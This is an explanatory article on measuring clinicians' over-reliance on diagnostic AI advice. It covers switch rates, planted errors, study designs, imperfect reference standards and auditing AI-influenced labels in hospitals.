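The harmful switch rate was 20 out of 70, or 29%, and the helpful switch rate was 86 out of 240, or 36%. So when the endoscopists first disagreed with the AI, they were only slightly more likely to change their answer if the AI was right than if it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 69% to 74%, while the AI alone was right in 85% of the readings.

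The 20 harmful switches can look trivial or serious depending on the denominator. They make up 1.9% of all readings, 16% of all changed answers and 29% of the readings in which such a switch was possible. According to the study's abstract, 9% of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect, but that figure is the 11 switches away from correct advice divided by all 122 changed answers. Of the 710 initially correct diagnoses, 31 (4%) actually became incorrect.

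The harmful switch rate is based on only 70 of the more than 1,000 readings. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 40%, and the true uncertainty is larger because each endoscopist contributed many readings.

A hospital needs both switch rates, because changing how a program presents its answers can raise both. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared ways of displaying AI advice that was right in 75% of trials. With one display, participants followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% and overrode 35.4%. The second display led to more correct decisions, about 67% compared with 62%, but only because correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice. At the same rates, an AI that was right half the time would have produced about 56% correct decisions with either display, because the second display made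 participants more willing to agree with the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong.

### Planted or natural errors

A program's natural errors tend to fall on difficult cases. Working alone, Roser's endoscopists were right in 73% of the readings where the AI was right but only 45% of those where it was wrong. Wrong advice therefore has fewer correct answers to overturn, and simply comparing clinicians' accuracy after right and wrong advice mixes the effect of the advice with the difficulty of the cases.

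Planted errors solve both problems. Researchers can show the same case with correct advice to half of the clinicians and with wrong advice to the other half, so the difficulty of the case cannot explain a difference between the two groups' answers. But the planted errors may be unlike the program's own. Clinicians can easily reject a crude error on an easy case, so an experiment full of such errors will underestimate over-reliance. If an expert writes the wrong answers to be persuasive, the experiment can overestimate it.

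Planted errors can be large. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), the wrong estimates of cancer risk differed from the correct ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. The radiology residents in the study often noticed that something was wrong, and their median confidence in the estimate fell from 4 out of 5 to 2. A real program's error of 10 or 15 points might arouse less suspicion, though it would also be less likely to change the decision.

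The share of wrong advice is also a compromise. If an AI is wrong in 5% of 1,000 readings and clinicians alone would be right in 70% of those, researchers could observe a switch from a right answer to a wrong one in only 35 readings. They therefore include far more errors than clinicians would normally meet, as in the experiments by Dratsch and by Taib. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, accepts in its guidance on testing detection software, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), that a trial in ordinary clinical conditions may be impractical when a disease is so rare that the trial would need too many patients.

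Enriching a test set with errors makes the overall accuracy in the experiment almost meaningless for a hospital. With the switch rates in the invented example, the same AI would seem useful in an experiment where it was wrong 20% of the time and harmful in one where it was wrong half the time. A hospital can correct for this by combining the switch rates with the program's actual error rate. Frequent errors may also make clinicians more suspicious of the AI, which is harder to correct for. Researchers could measure that effect by showing one group few errors and another group many, then comparing their harmful switch rates.

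### The same readers twice, or separate groups

In most experiments, people answer first, then see the AI's advice and can revise their answer. Raees and Papangelis found this sequence in 20 of the 22 reliance studies they reviewed. Researchers can see every switch directly, and nothing else has time to change. But the sequence is poor for studying omission errors, because the radiologist has already searched the whole image by the time the AI reports no abnormality. The experiment therefore cannot show whether seeing that result first would have made her search less. She may also want to defend an answer she has just given. Both effects would make over-reliance look rarer than it is in a hospital where the AI's marks are on the screen from the start.

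The alternative is two separate sessions, one with the AI and one without. This allows the AI to affect the search. If the gap between sessions is too short, readers remember the images or their own answers, which makes the two readings artificially alike and hides some switches. Readers remember less after a longer gap, but they also have more time to gain experience or change their habits.

People also change their minds about difficult images for no particular reason. In Roser's data, 11 correct answers turned wrong even though the AI had agreed with them, so those endoscopists cannot have been following its advice. Some of the 20 harmful switches may also have been ordinary inconsistency. Researchers can measure this inconsistency by having clinicians read some cases twice without the AI. If 10% of their correct answers turn wrong on the second reading, a harmful switch rate of 32% overstates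 the AI's influence.

The order of the sessions can also bias the results, as in Taib's experiment, where everyone first read the cases without the AI. Researchers can avoid this by giving each reader the AI for half of the cases in the first session and for the other half in the second.

Using separate groups of clinicians avoids the problems of memory and order, but the groups may differ in skill, and researchers can see only the net result of the switches. In the invented example, the group without advice would be right in 140 of 200 readings, and the group given wrong advice would be right in 105. The researchers would know that at least 35 correct answers had become wrong, but not that 45 had, while 10 wrong answers had become correct.

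Another limitation of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed is that 20 of the 22 tested novices, usually members of the public or paid online workers. Their switch rates are weak evidence of how often a radiologist who has read thousands of scans would switch.

### What readers know about the AI

Readers will probably check the AI more carefully if they know that the experiment is about over-reliance or have heard that some of the AI's answers are wrong. A demonstration in which the AI is always right encourages trust. Researchers have to tell readers something about the program, and the FDA guidance lists the user's knowledge of what a program can detect as a factor that may affect the results.

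*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* combines several of these choices. Nine radiologists, three at each of three levels of experience, read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart. In each session they saw the AI's marks for one set of scans but not the other, so practice could not explain the results. The errors were the program's own. In ten scans it had mistaken a loop, a small bulge at the origin of a branch or a tiny penetrating vessel for an aneurysm, and in the other ten it had marked only real aneurysms.

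The readers did not know the study's purpose or how many of the AI's marks were wrong. The researchers first showed them five scans on which the AI was right, to build trust. They also told the readers to look at the AI's marks before the original images. These choices encouraged reliance on the marks. The readers knew they were looking for aneurysms, which probably made them search more carefully than usual.

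When the three inexperienced readers saw the false marks, they called fewer arteries unremarkable and recommended more follow-up for these harmless findings. They recommended 21 MRI scans out of a possible 30 with the marks, and 9 without them. The moderately experienced readers recommended 9 with the marks and 7 without, and the very experienced readers recommended 6 with and 8 without. The program also helped the inexperienced readers, who found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it.

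Counting the readers who moved away from "certainly not present" is a sensitive way to detect the AI's influence, but it does not show how many of those moves were harmful. A reader who moved from "certainly not present" to "likely not present" still had the right diagnosis. When answers were classed only as aneurysm present or absent, the inexperienced readers' specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a difference that could be due to chance.

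The findings about experience also depend on only three people in each group. The reference standard was the agreement of two senior neuroradiologists, because only one patient had the definitive X-ray of the arteries. Since every scan had at least one mark, the experiment could not show what happens when the program misses an aneurysm, which many of the readers assumed it would rarely do.

In practice, a mark would deserve less trust than in this experiment. The researchers assume that 2% of patients have an aneurysm and that a typical program has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 83.5%. At those rates, about 16% of all scans would have a false alarm, and only about one marked scan in ten would contain an aneurysm, compared with half in the experiment. Radiologists who saw this many false alarms would probably learn to dismiss more of them. But two readers said they would feel obliged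 to order follow-up for a mark even if they doubted it, because they feared legal consequences, and an experiment that recorded only their diagnosis would miss this.

### Scoring the diagnosis or the decision

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents 15 written descriptions of breast-imaging findings, without any images. ChatGPT had written the cases, and two radiologists had checked them and agreed on the correct answers. Every resident saw each case once, with an estimate of cancer risk that was either correct or deliberately wrong and a sentence interpreting it. The residents chose a BI-RADS category and then a course of action, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening, and the researchers scored both choices.

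| | Correct AI estimate | Wrong AI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All residents: category right | 72.7% | 62.0% |
| All residents: management right | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Early-stage residents: category right | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Early-stage residents: management right | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents: category right | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Advanced residents: management right | 90.7% | 89.3% |

If the researchers had scored only the category, they would have reported a fall of about 11 points that could have been due to chance. Scores for management decisions, which determine whether a patient has a biopsy, fell by almost 17 points. The effect occurred almost entirely among the early-stage residents, who also did worse at choosing the category.

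Dusunceli Atman and colleagues report that when residents chose the right category despite a wrong AI estimate, they still followed the AI to the wrong management in 19.4% of cases. The residents had apparently interpreted the findings correctly but deferred to the AI on what to do about them. The opposite pattern, wrong category but right management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. The researchers conclude that residents defer more readily on treatment than on interpreting findings.

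That comparison does not fit the study's totals. With wrong estimates, residents chose the right category 93 times and the right management 101 times, so right management with the wrong category must have occurred eight more times than the reverse. If residents chose the wrong management in 18 of the 93 cases with the right category (19.4%), they must have chosen the right management with the wrong category 26 times, or in 17% of the 150 evaluations. The 18 cases are still a good reason to score management, but they do not show that wrong management after a right category is the more common pattern.

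Another possible explanation for the larger effect on management is that many early-stage residents took the decision to biopsy directly from the AI. In malignant cases where the AI's estimate was correct, they chose the right category in only 11 of 25 evaluations but the right management in 23. When the estimate was wrong, they chose the right management in 12 of 25. As in Dratsch's experiment, some of this drop could be due to the loss of good advice, and measuring how much would require a group of residents who saw no estimate. The study also could not show whether anyone changed a decision, because no resident saw the same case twice.

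### Wrong advice from an AI or from anyone

The same missing comparison complicates a trial of advice from a language model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases. The trial's registry entry on MedPath describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

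Doctors who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. Three doctors did the scoring without knowing which group each answer came from.

These averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. They appear to include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If so, the loss in the cases with flawed advice was about twice the average. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all.

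The score also combines points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, the doctor's preferred diagnosis and the next steps they proposed, according to the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025). A doctor who copied a flawed recommendation could lose points in every part, so the total does not show whether the harm was mainly to diagnosis or to management.

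Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source would have this effect. The doctors might have done just as badly if the same errors had come from a colleague's note or a textbook. The trial cannot rule this out, because both groups had ChatGPT and nobody received the same errors from a person. It therefore shows that wrong recommendations make doctors' answers worse, but not that the doctors deferred to ChatGPT because it was a machine.

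To find out whether doctors defer to AI specifically or follow advice in general, researchers would need another group of doctors who received the same flawed text presented as a colleague's opinion. Doctors would be deferring specifically to the AI if this group scored better than the group told the text came from AI, and following advice in general if it scored as badly. Researchers would also need a group with no advice to show whether doctors with flawed recommendations do worse than doctors on their own.

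Such a trial would have to be larger. Qazi's team planned for 25 doctors in each group, enough to detect a difference of 8 points. The difference between the effects of wrong advice from an AI and from a colleague may well be smaller, and detecting a difference of 4 points would take about four times as many doctors per group.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested how 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine responded to advice on chest X-rays. Each doctor read eight cases, six with correct advice and two with wrong advice. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

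Compared with correct advice, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points among the radiologists and 38 among the other doctors. Labeling the advice as AI made no significant difference in either group. The radiologists rated advice lower in quality when it was labeled as AI, but they followed it just as often. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, although a nonsignificant result does not prove that the label has no effect.

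Gaube and colleagues also report large differences between individuals, but each radiologist received wrong advice only twice. About 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times, and another 28% did so neither time. If all radiologists had had an even chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, a quarter would have been wrong both times and a quarter right both times by luck alone. To identify clinicians who are especially prone to over-reliance, an experiment would have to give each of them many more wrong answers.

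Two other studies suggest that the source of the advice sometimes matters. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up that used only correct advice, doctors were more accurate when they believed the advice came from an AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that a second reader would correct a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from an AI as when it came from a person. However, the AI and human errors in that study were not identical, and the AI's may have been easier to spot. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms than the human readers.

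Gaube's experiment varied only the label on the advice, so it leaves out other differences between an AI and a colleague. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice, and that they can discuss it with the colleague. An AI's answer may appear before the doctor has looked, and in every case. The same wrong advice might therefore do more harm coming from an AI in a hospital than it did in the experiment, where every doctor received advice in the same way.

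## Deciding what counts as the right diagnosis when no test can confirm it

To count how often clinicians follow wrong AI advice, researchers have to decide when the advice was wrong. Roser's team could tell because pathologists had examined tissue from every patient. Many other researchers have only the opinion of experts who looked at the same image as the AI. The experts' mistakes then distort measurements of both the AI's accuracy and the behaviour of the clinicians who use it.

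### When the AI and the experts miss the same patients

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are ill. The experts who set the reference standard miss 40 of them but raise no false alarms, so their standard lists 160 patients as ill and 840 as healthy. The table shows how three programs, which also raise no false alarms, would score against this standard.

| | True sensitivity | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
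|---|---|---|---|
| AI misses the same 40 patients as the experts | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| AI misses 40 patients, unrelated to the experts' misses | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| AI finds all 200 ill patients | 100% | 100% | 95% |

The program that misses the same patients as the experts gets a perfect score, while the program that diagnoses every patient correctly has the lowest specificity, because the 40 patients whom only it found count as false alarms.

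The same problem distorts clinicians' scores. If a radiologist finds one of the 40 missed tumours after the AI has called the scan clear, the study records her as rejecting correct advice. If she accepts the AI's answer, the study records her as right, so over-reliance on the AI for those 40 scans would look like good judgment.

*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains that an imperfect reference standard often makes a program's accuracy look too low when their errors are unrelated, and too high when their errors are strongly correlated. Comparisons between two tests are less distorted. In simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated differences in sensitivity and specificity were badly biased only when one test shared the standard's errors and the other did not. That could easily happen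 if researchers used radiologists' opinions as the standard for comparing a blood test with an AI trained on radiologists' labels.

In dentistry, for example, Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI programs that look for inflammation around the root of a tooth. In 33 of them, the standard for a correct diagnosis was a human reading of the same image the AI had analysed, and in one more the standard could not be determined. Yet in a study of human cadavers, a single digital X-ray revealed only 27% of the lesions confirmed under a microscope, while cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional scan, revealed 89%.

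Alkhattab and Bokhary calculate that a program with a reported sensitivity of 90% would have a true sensitivity of about 26% if the dentists who labeled the X-rays found 27% of the disease and the program merely reproduced their labels. This figure is hypothetical, because a program might also detect lesions that dentists overlook. One commercial platform had a sensitivity of 92.3% when compared with readings of the same X-rays in one study, and 47.9% when compared with CT in another. The studies covered different patients, and one included only 60 teeth, so the choice of standard may explain only part of the gap.

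Hiding the AI's answer from the experts prevents incorporation bias, in which the result of the test being evaluated becomes part of the standard. But the AI and the experts can still miss the same lesion if the image shows it poorly. Only information that the AI did not have, such as a CT scan or a tissue sample, can reveal that error. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error (2026)* gives evidence that the same images are difficult for both people and programs. Dermatologists correctly diagnosed 66.2% of the skin images that every neural network had classified correctly, and their accuracy was much lower on images that the networks had misclassified.

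### Substitutes for a confirmatory test

The usual substitutes for a confirming test, from strongest to weakest, are delayed follow-up, a combination of tests, an expert panel that has not seen the AI's answer, and a single report. This order is only a rule of thumb, since a panel with two years of medical records may be more reliable than a combination of poor tests.

Delayed follow-up checks a diagnosis against what happens to the patient later. In *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department*, researchers used it to establish why patients had fainted. They accepted a diagnosis if the treating doctor, a research doctor and the one-year follow-up all supported it. Three specialists reviewed the other cases and met to discuss those on which they disagreed. The main drawback of follow-up is the long wait. It typically fails, as with mammograms, when patients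 move away or nobody can tell when the disease began. In the syncope study, the specialists did not review cases in which both doctors and the follow-up agreed, so an error that both doctors made could go undetected if nothing in the following year exposed it.

A composite reference standard combines the results of several imperfect tests using a fixed rule. For example, *Evaluation of the recombinant protein Sh-TSP-2 for the serological diagnosis* classed patients as having schistosomiasis, a parasitic infection, if microscopy was positive or if at least two of three other tests were. The rule treats every patient alike, but a hospital has to pay for all the tests. The three other tests were also the ones under evaluation, so if two made the same mistake, the rule could count it as correct. The veterinary study that included the AI's answer when deciding the correct diagnosis had the same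 flaw.

The rule can also be too lenient or too strict. Suppose researchers class a patient as ill if any of three tests is positive, and each test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. If the tests' errors are unrelated, the rule will label about 14% of healthy people ill. Requiring all three tests to be positive would nearly eliminate these false alarms but miss more of the ill patients.

An expert panel can weigh evidence that does not fit a fixed rule, such as symptoms, scans and the response to treatment. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* reviewed 318 studies that used such panels, most often with three experts. In 33% of the studies, the experts judged each case separately, and the researchers typically took the majority view. In 27% the panel discussed every case, in 11% it discussed only disagreements, and in 8% another expert broke ties.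 The other studies did not clearly describe their procedure. Discussion can correct an oversight, but *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that "strong personalities" may sway the outcome. Researchers should therefore record each expert's opinion before any discussion.

In 18% of the studies, the expert panel saw the result of the test being evaluated. Seeing the result gives the experts more information, but they may rely on it too much, so Kellerhuis and colleagues recommend withholding it. They also advise researchers to keep the cases on which the panel disagrees, because dropping the hardest cases makes a test look more accurate than it is.

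A panel's main demand is on specialists' time, and it typically fails when all its members make the same error. A different panel might also reach different conclusions. *Eustachian tube dysfunction* describes a check for this that takes little extra work. The researchers divided six experts into two panels and had both assess 20 of the patients to measure how well the panels agreed.

The weakest substitute is a single report from the hospital's files. It costs almost nothing, and software can extract diagnoses from many thousands of reports. But one doctor wrote it, perhaps with the AI's answer on the screen, and may have left out findings that seemed unimportant. The software also makes mistakes. If 50 of 1,000 reports describe pneumonia, a language model might correctly label 45 of them but wrongly label 19 of the other 950 (2%). A diagnostic AI that never made a mistake would then match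 only 45 of the 64 pneumonia labels, so its sensitivity would appear to be 70%. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence (2025)* warns that developers who test programs only against such labels risk rewarding them for reproducing the labeling errors.

Poor reference standards may help explain why diagnostic programs are less accurate in clinical studies than in development studies. Ridley's *Are studies on AI for tuberculosis really valid?* describes a review of 53 studies of programs that detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays. The review measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a program scores a random ill patient higher than a random healthy one. The median AUC was 0.88 in development studies and 0.75 in clinical studies. The reviewers attributed the gap partly to using human readers instead of laboratory tests as the standard,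 and also to training and testing programs on the same databases.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Latent class analysis estimates the accuracy of several imperfect tests from how often they agree, without treating any of them as correct. It assumes every patient belongs to one of two hidden classes, ill or healthy. It then estimates the number of ill patients and the error rates of the tests that best explain the test results.

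A simplified case shows how comparing radiologists' readings can give the number of ill patients without a confirmatory test. Three radiologists separately read scans from 1,000 patients, 200 of whom are ill. Each radiologist finds 80% of the ill patients and raises no false alarms, and their misses are unrelated. Radiologists A and B both call 128 patients ill. All 128 must be ill, since nobody raises false alarms. Radiologist C calls about 102 of these 128 ill, so C's sensitivity is about 80%. C calls 160 patients ill in total, and 160 ÷ 0.8 gives 200 ill patients, which is the correct number.

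Real radiologists raise false alarms, so the analysis has to estimate seven numbers together: the share of patients who are ill, and the sensitivity and specificity of each of the three radiologists. Their yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, whose frequencies must add up to 100%, so only seven frequencies can vary freely. As *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels (2026)* points out, this is just enough to estimate seven unknowns. No information is left over to test the model, so it can fit the data well even when its assumptions are false.

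The analysis depends on conditional independence, which means that one reader's error does not make another's more likely, either among ill patients or among healthy ones. Readers who have seen the same AI's output violate this assumption. Suppose the AI misses 40 of the 200 ill patients, and all three radiologists follow it on those 40 and find the other 160. C now agrees with A and B about every patient they call ill, so the analysis estimates that all three have 100% sensitivity and that only 160 patients are ill. Adding more radiologists who followed the same AI would still leave the other 40 out of the estimate.

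Statisticians can allow for related errors if they have enough tests and know which ones are likely to fail together. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated* analyzes five tests for campylobacter, a gut bacterium, in 623 patient samples. Three of the tests used the same type of method, and the best model allowed their errors to be related. Five tests provide 31 independent frequencies and the basic model has 11 unknowns, which left spare information to estimate how those errors were related.

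If every reader has seen the AI's output, there is no unaffected result to compare with theirs. *Debiased Inference* suggests repeating the analysis with different subsets of at least three measurements. Conflicting estimates would reveal a problem, but matching estimates would not prove that the measurements' errors are independent, because the AI may have caused the same error in every subset. A better design includes readers who have not seen the AI's output and, if possible, a test that does not use the image.

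### Rescoring the same answers

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how much the choice of standard matters by scoring the same answers twice. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis on 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI and once without. In the AI session, students answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The X-rays came from a public collection, and the AI had learned from other X-rays in it, with labels from the same source.

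The researchers scored the answers first against the collection's labels and then against the judgment of one radiologist and two radiology residents, who had not seen those labels or the AI's answers. This panel considered 23 of the 50 images indeterminate, so the researchers excluded those images from the main analysis. The table shows how the students' answers changed after they saw the AI's answers.

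| Images | Standard | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong | Net gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | Original labels | 184 | 59 | 4.9 points |
| 23 indeterminate | Original labels | 116 | 26 | 7.7 points |
| 27 clear | Original labels | 68 | 33 | 2.5 points |
| 27 clear | Panel | 61 | 40 | 1.5 points |

The AI's help raised students' scores by 4.9 points under the original labels and 1.5 under the panel's. Most of that difference came from leaving out the 23 indeterminate images, since the gain under the original labels was only 2.5 points on the other 27. On the indeterminate images, the AI had mainly steered students toward the original label, which the panel did not consider clearly right or wrong. The researchers also compared the two sessions using all 50 images, counting the indeterminate ones first as healthy and then as diseased. The AI made no significant difference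 either way.

The panel's judgment may have been no better than the original labels. Its members often disagreed about whether a knee was diseased, with a kappa of 0.38 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Baltay and colleagues therefore conclude only that the result depended on which expert standard they used. The sizes of the gains are also weak evidence about clinicians, because the students had no medical training and the researchers deliberately chose a mediocre AI.

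The new standard also changed how often, and on which images, students seemed to over-rely on the AI. On the 27 clear images, they agreed with a wrong AI in 11.4% of answers under the original labels and 7.8% under the panel's. The panel found disease in five knees that the collection labeled healthy. The AI also found disease in three of them, so 101 answers that had counted as over-reliance now counted as correct. It missed the disease in the other two, so 51 answers that had counted as correct now counted as over-reliance.

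### When treatment removes the outcome

When doctors predict that a comatose patient will not recover after cardiac arrest and withdraw life support, the patient's death can seem to confirm the prediction, as with the patient denied ECMO. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied 2,391 patients at one centre. For 1,431 of them (60%), the outcome with continued treatment was unknowable because they died after doctors withdrew life support, or died from organ failure or another arrest.

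The researchers asked 38 experts to estimate how likely these patients would have been to wake and leave hospital alive if treatment had continued. Groups of three or four experts reviewed each case by video, with the original brain scans and recordings, and then made separate estimates. In 64% of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, and in 48% the experts disagreed about whether it reached 1%. But 1% is a low threshold, and at least one expert gave a chance of 10% or more in only 14% of cases. The experts also knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. The reviews took 1,032 hours of experts' time, so few hospitals could repeat them routinely.

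In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used these estimates to evaluate prediction models. They scored the models separately on 1,068 patients with known outcomes and 1,429 whose outcomes were unknowable. For the second group, they measured how far each model's probability of recovery was from the experts' average estimate.

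Two of the models had almost the same AUC, 0.882 and 0.884, on patients with known outcomes. On patients without known outcomes, the first model's probabilities differed from the experts' by an average of 41 percentage points and the second's by only 5. A hospital that compared only AUCs would have missed this difference.

However, the second model came closer to the experts by giving patients in general a lower chance of recovery, including those who did recover. On patients with known outcomes, its Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, was 0.407. That is worse than the first model's 0.116, and worse than the 0.25 that would result from giving everyone a 50% chance. The experts' estimates are also opinions, so a model that matches them may reproduce their pessimism. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both results and choosing between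 models according to the harm that each kind of error would cause. They add that the same problem arises when a triage decision determines who gets the tests that would establish a diagnosis.

### Scoring cases on which experts disagree

Researchers often turn a split opinion into a single correct answer by majority vote. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make a weak program look as good as an expert. If three of five radiologists see pneumonia, another radiologist with similar training has about a 60% chance of agreeing with the majority, while a coin toss has a 50% chance. If all five agree, another radiologist will nearly always match them, but the coin toss still has a 50% chance. Results on difficult cases therefore barely distinguish experts from random guessing. Elangovan and colleagues add that having another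 doctor settle a disagreement does not make the answer certain, because a different doctor might have settled it the other way.

In one study, five radiologists read 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, and their majority answer counted as correct. Three other radiologists who read the same images averaged 95% accuracy on findings with near-complete agreement among the five, and 63% on findings where the five had split three to two.

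The gap between people and AI also varied with how much the five radiologists agreed. For tubes, pacemakers and other devices, the researchers used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are right. When all five agreed, the three other radiologists scored 0.98 and the AI models scored more than 0.20 lower. When the five split three to two, the other radiologists scored 0.72 and the AI models about 0.76. An average over all the images would have hidden how much worse the models were at spotting devices that the radiologists agreed were there.

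Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement. This is better than dropping the disputed cases, which may be the ones where clinicians most want help.

Another option is to record the experts' disagreement in the label. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations (2025)* describes scoring AI against probabilities instead of a single yes or no. If three of five experts see a condition, the label is 0.6, and an AI that gives a probability of 60% scores better than one that gives 99%. With a majority vote, the label would be 1, and the overconfident AI would score better. Gitau recommends similar labels for training, so that a program can learn which cases are borderline.

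### Reports edited with AI as the next set of labels

A hospital's archive gradually becomes less useful as a standard once AI helps to write it. The AI drafts a report, a radiologist edits and signs it, and software later extracts a diagnosis from the signed text. Developers use that diagnosis to test or train the next version of the AI, so any error the radiologist accepted becomes part of the standard.

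The AI described earlier misses 40 of 200 ill patients, so its true sensitivity is 80%. If radiologists correct 10 of those misses, the signed reports list 170 patients as ill. Measured against those reports, the AI found 160 of 170 patients, an apparent sensitivity of 94%. If the radiologists had corrected 30 misses, its apparent sensitivity would have been 84%. The AI's apparent sensitivity therefore rises as radiologists over-rely on it more. With only 10 corrections, a new version that found all 200 patients would appear to raise 30 false alarms, and the developers might reject it.

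An AI's average agreement with readers can stay about the same even when many of their labels change. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) compared an AI's answers with labels that five readers had given to cell nuclei in breast tissue, first without suggestions from an algorithm and later with them. The AI agreed with about 55% of the labels in both conditions. But in 19.6% of the 5,188 pairs of labels, the reader agreed with the AI in one condition and not in the other. About as many labels changed to match the AI's answer as changed to differ from it.

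Some of these changes may have been ordinary inconsistency, and the readers always worked without suggestions first. The suggestions also came from a different algorithm than the AI being evaluated, so there was little reason to expect the readers to agree with that AI more often. Testing the AI that had made the suggestions would be more likely to produce a misleadingly high score.

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability (2026)* describes an extreme case in which researchers repeatedly trained models on chest X-ray reports that earlier models had written. The share of images reported as normal rose from 40.1% to 95.2%, although the images stayed the same. The study also reports that the models eventually found a collapsed lung in 95.2% of images, which is hard to reconcile with calling almost all of them normal, so the exact figures are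 doubtful. In a hospital, radiologists' corrections should slow such a decline, but radiologists can correct only the errors they notice.

Developers could keep AI-influenced reports out of test sets if hospitals recorded where each label came from. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend this for labels written by AI, and hospitals could do the same for reports that clinicians edit. They would need to save the original draft, the signed report and the version of the AI, and record whether the radiologist saw the AI's answer before reading the image. Reports written before a hospital introduced the AI are free of its influence, but they become less representative as scanners and patients change.

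Hospitals also need a steady supply of new diagnostic labels from readers who have seen neither the AI's answer nor the signed report. These readers should review a random selection of cases, including ones where the radiologist accepted the AI's draft unchanged. Where possible, they should also have later scans or laboratory results that the AI did not have. Alkhattab and Bokhary recommend describing the result as agreement with expert reading, rather than accuracy in detecting the disease, if the readers had only the image the AI used.

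Some of these cases should form a sealed test set that developers never use to build or adjust the AI. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that even a sealed set stops being independent once developers use its results to revise the AI. If developers test ten versions on it and release the one with the highest score, they may have chosen the version that best matches the set's remaining errors. They should therefore make the final comparison on cases they didn't use to choose that version.

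## Estimating the errors missed in routine use

A hospital that uses a diagnostic AI has thousands of signed results but a confirmed diagnosis for only some of them. It can still estimate how many ill patients it misses. To do so, it has to record the AI's answer and the clinician's answer separately for every case. It then reviews the cases where they disagree and checks a random sample of those that both called negative.

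### Recording both answers

An audit can use the same record that developers need for tracing labels: the AI's original answer and version, the signed report, and whether the clinician saw the AI's answer first. The hospital should also record which scanner was used.

The hospital's record of the AI's output should also include the position of any marks. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes 18 women whose cancers were found after a negative mammogram. The AI had given 10 of the 18 mammograms an intermediate or elevated risk score, but had marked the tumour in only 3 of them. A hospital that recorded only the scores would have credited the AI with detecting 10 cancers.

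A laboratory at the Mayo Clinic in the US keeps this kind of record. It uses a neural network to search blood and bone marrow for leukaemia cells that remain after treatment, and a technologist reviews the result. Seheult, Otteson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* that the laboratory saves the network's classification of every cell before the review and compares it with the corrected version. A dashboard then shows the network's sensitivity and specificity.

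Those figures treat the technologist's version as correct, so the network would appear to improve if technologists corrected fewer of its errors. Edited reports have the same problem.

### Why reviewing disagreements is not enough

When the AI and the clinician disagree, one of them is wrong, so reviewing disagreements is an efficient way to find errors. But it misses errors they share. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* tested programs that look for brain bleeds on 3,902 scans. Two radiologists and all three programs called 3,517 of the scans negative. Reviewers examined only the other 385 and confirmed 176 bleeds, including 8 that both radiologists had missed. If all five had missed a bleed, the study would have counted the scan as negative. Such cases are probably rare with five readings per scan, but the study cannot show how rare.

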